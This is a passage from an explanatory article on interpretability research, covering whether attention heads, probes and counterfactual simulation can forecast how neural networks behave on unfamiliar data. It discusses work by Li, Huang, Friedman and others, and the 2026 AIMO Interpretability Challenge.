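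The effect of disabling attention depended on the kind of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to the violating positions. Disabling attention in networks with these heads weakened the nesting rule, as expected. Sign-matching heads give more weight to violating positions only if the last bracket is itself at a violating position. On the new strings, which all end with equal counts, they favour the other positions. Disabling attention in networks with these heads strengthened the nesting rule, although both kinds of head were about equally good signs that a network followed it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

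The presence of a component in a model can predict a behaviour that the component works against. Similarly, a fire engine outside a house is good evidence of a fire, but sending it away makes the fire worse. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

However, this surprising result concerns heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, disabling attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. The patterns behind the forecast were therefore less misleading about causes than the surprising result suggests.

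The experiment shows more clearly that tests on familiar data can mislead. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often changed the answers on new strings substantially. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Li and colleagues think networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, switching off an X-ray network's marker detector might not lower accuracy on held-out images, even if the network depended on the marker at another hospital.

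### Turning statements into questions

The team repeated the forecast with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

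All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seed, so their training settings could not help predict how they would handle new sentences. The researchers predicted that a network would use the main-clause rule on new sentences if an attention head in its first three layers regularly gave the main clause's auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 per cent used the rule, and these made up 85 per cent of all the networks that did.

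These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks used the main-clause rule. Forecasting that rule for every network would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for the forecast from heads. The AUROC of 0.76 also shows that the heads contained some information, but using them would have improved few decisions.

The familiar data also don't justify calling these heads "main auxiliary-detecting". In every familiar sentence the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detected the first auxiliary would have passed the same test. The bracket experiment doesn't have this problem, because familiar strings do contain violating positions.

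Disabling the heads in these 59 networks had an average effect of less than one percentage point on accuracy for new sentences, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. So in these networks, the heads neither carried out the rule nor suppressed it in a way that this test could detect.

### Forecasting whether a single answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether each answer from one much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be correct when the question was asked in a different way.

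In one task, a language model has to determine whether an item's price falls within a range. This takes two checks, one against the lower limit and one against the upper. Earlier researchers located the results of these checks inside a model by copying internal activity from one question to another. Suppose the range is $3 to $8. The model answers yes for an item at $5 and no for an item at $9. If someone copies the activity that represents the upper check from the $9 question into the $5 question, the model should now answer no, although the text of the $5 question hasn't changed. When this works reliably, the copied activity helps cause the answer.

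Huang and colleagues use this to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, a technique they call counterfactual simulation. They copy the activity for each check from the new question, which might contain an unfamiliar currency sign, into several familiar questions that the model answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the new question's checks imply, it is probably still using its usual method, and they predict a correct answer. If the results are erratic, they predict a mistake. The technique needs no examples of wrong answers. It would probably miss cases where the model uses its usual method but misreads a number, since a clearly represented wrong value would also pass the test.

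They compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its answer. The other trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives one change for each of the five tasks and the AUROC of the forecasts. Half of the test answers were correct.

| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe at the last word | Counterfactual simulation |
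|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Another currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name is not repeated? | Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | Another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Obey an order not to discuss Harry Potter | Rephrased request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

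Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, with an average gain of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The gains were largest on the price and name tasks, where researchers already understood the steps the model takes. On the exam questions and the Harry Potter task, they understood only some of the steps, and the advantage over using the model's confidence was small.

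Forecasters can fail under shift too, as the probe did. On familiar price questions it had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, so a team that chose its forecasting method on held-out data would have chosen the probe. With a new currency sign, its AUROC fell to 0.627. The probe had presumably learned cues to a correct answer that held only for the familiar wording, much as an X-ray model learns a hospital's markers.

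On the city task, the team showed the model two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. They could vary how hard the change was by choosing a different country for the examples. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its behaviour equally well, both scoring about 0.93. Looking inside the model was more useful with examples from Suriname, where its accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

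### Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

Both teams found that a model's internals on familiar data help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, and both argue that researchers should judge interpretations partly by how well they support such predictions. But Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to reach its answer remain reliable when the data change. Li and colleagues argue that an indicator can be useful whatever its causal role, and cite the heads that predicted a rule even though they suppressed it.

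The results are compatible because the teams predicted different things. Li and colleagues asked which of two rules a network had learned, and compared many networks trained in similar ways. A side effect of learning the nesting rule is good evidence that a network has learned it, just as red hair can help predict a person's response to painkillers without causing it. Huang and colleagues asked whether one model's usual method was still working on a particular question. An internal feature that plays no part in that method may stay the same when the method fails, or change when the method still works.

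The teams also tested for causation differently. Li and colleagues flattened all of a network's attention, a crude intervention whose effect a backup mechanism could hide. Huang and colleagues copied a specific value and checked that the answer changed in a specific way. A causal role was not enough to predict correctness in their study either. Some activity in the model's early layers strongly affected the answer but was a poor guide to whether it was correct, probably because the model computed that activity properly even when it went on to answer incorrectly.

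For a buyer, the two kinds of forecast differ mainly in their assumptions. A forecast from a non-causal sign depends on the new model resembling the models in which researchers found the sign. This is the same problem as with held-out data, but with whole models in place of images. A causal forecast depends on the task still needing the same steps in the new setting. Huang and colleagues ensured this by changing only details that should not affect the answer. The assumption would have failed in the asthma case, because using the model would have changed the patients' treatment.

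The causal role matters even more for claim C, that an interpretation lets people repair a model. A programmer who wanted a network to stop following the nesting rule might disable its sign-matching heads, because they are such a good indicator that a network follows the rule. But disabling them would make the network follow the rule more closely.

A forecast can also be much more specific. Li and colleagues mention work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied a counting task in a language model. They used its attention patterns to predict a specific way it would fail, then built a kind of visual illusion for the model to confirm the prediction. This is closer to what the pneumonia researchers did when they predicted that the asthma rule would lead to deaths, and a forecast of this kind can be clearly wrong.

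### Explanations that match the model only on familiar data

An explanation that matches a model on familiar data can still make the model look better or worse at transfer than it is. Dan Friedman and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, partly with another bracket task. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, to predict which type of closing bracket came next. The models were perfect on held-out strings, nearly perfect on bracket arrangements absent from the training data, and right about 75 per cent of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

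An attention head weights positions in the input by comparing lists of numbers, one for each position. Researchers often simplify these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues put such simplified lists back into the network. With four directions kept, the simplified network's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar arrangements of the input, but on unfamiliar ones they often differed and were worse.

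A different simplification, which forced the head to attend to only one position at a time, had the opposite effect. The simplified network matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Networks that complete computer code gave similar results. They were trained on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, and their simplified versions were less faithful on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The mismatch was larger for some kinds of prediction than others. Friedman and colleagues suggest that it is worst where a network has to use one feature precisely, and less severe where many local clues point to the same answer, because losing some of them matters less.

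*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a likely reason for such failures. It describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two largest directions of variation kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one unless at least four directions were kept. A summary that keeps only the largest directions can therefore leave out what a network relies on in difficult cases.

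Sparse autoencoders, which made it possible to remove gender from the profession classifier, have also had trouble with new data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on many text-classification tasks. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier write-up by members of this group as showing some promise when training data are scarce or corrupted, but frequent failure on out-of-distribution data. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and said they would give this research lower priority. Li and colleagues cite both groups as evidence that a feature that affects a model on one kind of data may not do so on another.

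The features can also depend on chance. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features. Two analysts could then find different features in the same X-ray model and make different forecasts about the next hospital, with nothing in the familiar data to show which was right.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) compare mechanistic methods with older ones and name poor performance under distribution shift as the limitation of mechanistic methods. They add that a component that appears responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have almost no effect with another set.

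### Proposals for a common test

Several 2026 papers argue that interpretability researchers should routinely make forecasts. Biderman and colleagues compare the field with biology. In 1862 Charles Darwin saw an orchid with nectar at the end of a spur almost 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue must exist in Madagascar. Biologists found it more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues say AI researchers rarely make such predictions, except about a model's overall loss, which developers can forecast reasonably well from the model's size and the amount of computation used to train it.

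Besides successful prediction, they want theories that explain why training produces a behaviour, since someone could fit a curve to past results and forecast well without understanding anything. Li and colleagues are content with a reliable sign, which would be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy a model. But if nobody has tested the sign in conditions like the hospital's, an explanation becomes valuable because it gives some reason to expect the sign to work there.

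Lee and colleagues set out three standards that interpretations should meet before anyone uses them to evaluate a model. A claim must be falsifiable, it must be reproducible, and it must predict something. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
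| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are judgements, and the bracket experiment is evidence against at least one of them. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make testable predictions, most of which were correct. That rating may still be fair for the common practice of looking at one model's attention and describing what it seems to do.

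So far, forecasts have succeeded under narrow conditions. The bracket networks had 53,000 to 153,000 parameters, the question networks had about 19 million, and Llama-3-8B has 8 billion. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Li and colleagues expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, and warn that readable patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the possible rules in advance. Huang and colleagues needed an account of how the model does each task, though a partial one was sometimes enough. Both teams chose the shift themselves, so neither had to work out how the new setting would differ.

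Entrants in a competition announced in 2026 make the same kind of forecast about much stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for systems that solve very hard mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The Fields Model Initiative, on its *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, describes this as telling robust from spurious reasoning.

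To label the answers, mathematicians write each problem as a template with a short program that computes the solution. One problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The program works out the correct length for other side lengths, so the organisers can produce as many variants as they like and see whether the model fails on most of them. Early tests found variants that misled even OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

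The plan was to use 180 problems, half of them unpublished, and at least eight models. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample, using a model with about 8 billion parameters. A probe of the model's internal activity had an accuracy of at most 58 per cent, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning had at most 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe's margin of error was 7.5 points, so its advantage over guessing is small and uncertain. Confidence also did better than internal activity for some of the tasks in the Llama experiments.

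Entrants may use anything from the model's parameters to statistics of its outputs. A high score would therefore show that someone can forecast robustness, but the organisers would have to look at how the winning method works to see whether interpretation helped. The final test is also small, with about 240 cases from only 30 problems. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 8.8 percentage points if the cases are independent, but the margin could be as wide as 25 points if a method tends to be right or wrong about a whole problem at once. The organisers scheduled a workshop on the competition for 11 December 2026.
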